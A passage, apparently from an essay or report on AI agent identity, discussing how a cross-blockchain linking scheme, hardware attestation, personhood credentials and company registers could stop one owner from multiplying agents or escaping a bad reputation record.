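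*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* links an agent's entries on several blockchains to one main account. Each entry can belong to only one main account at a time, and a penalty stays on the agent's record even if the owner unlinks the entry that earned it. This prevents an agent from escaping a bad record by moving to another blockchain. However, the owner can still open a new main account with new entries, so TAP doesn't limit how many identities one owner can have.

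Krishanamachari and Rajesh would give extra weight for technical attestation, which uses protected hardware to show which program is running. Attestation could confirm that a rater uses an approved model and unaltered instructions, but a thousand copies on a thousand rented machines would all pass the check.

Limiting the number of copies that count requires linking each agent to a person or organisation that can't be copied. A personhood credential could provide that link for agents that act for individuals, if each credential covered only a fixed number of agents. It would not show that an agent's ratings reflect the holder's opinion, or that two holders' agents make different mistakes. A company register could provide the link for firms, but one person may own many companies, so a cap per firm would also need reliable records of who ultimately owns each one.
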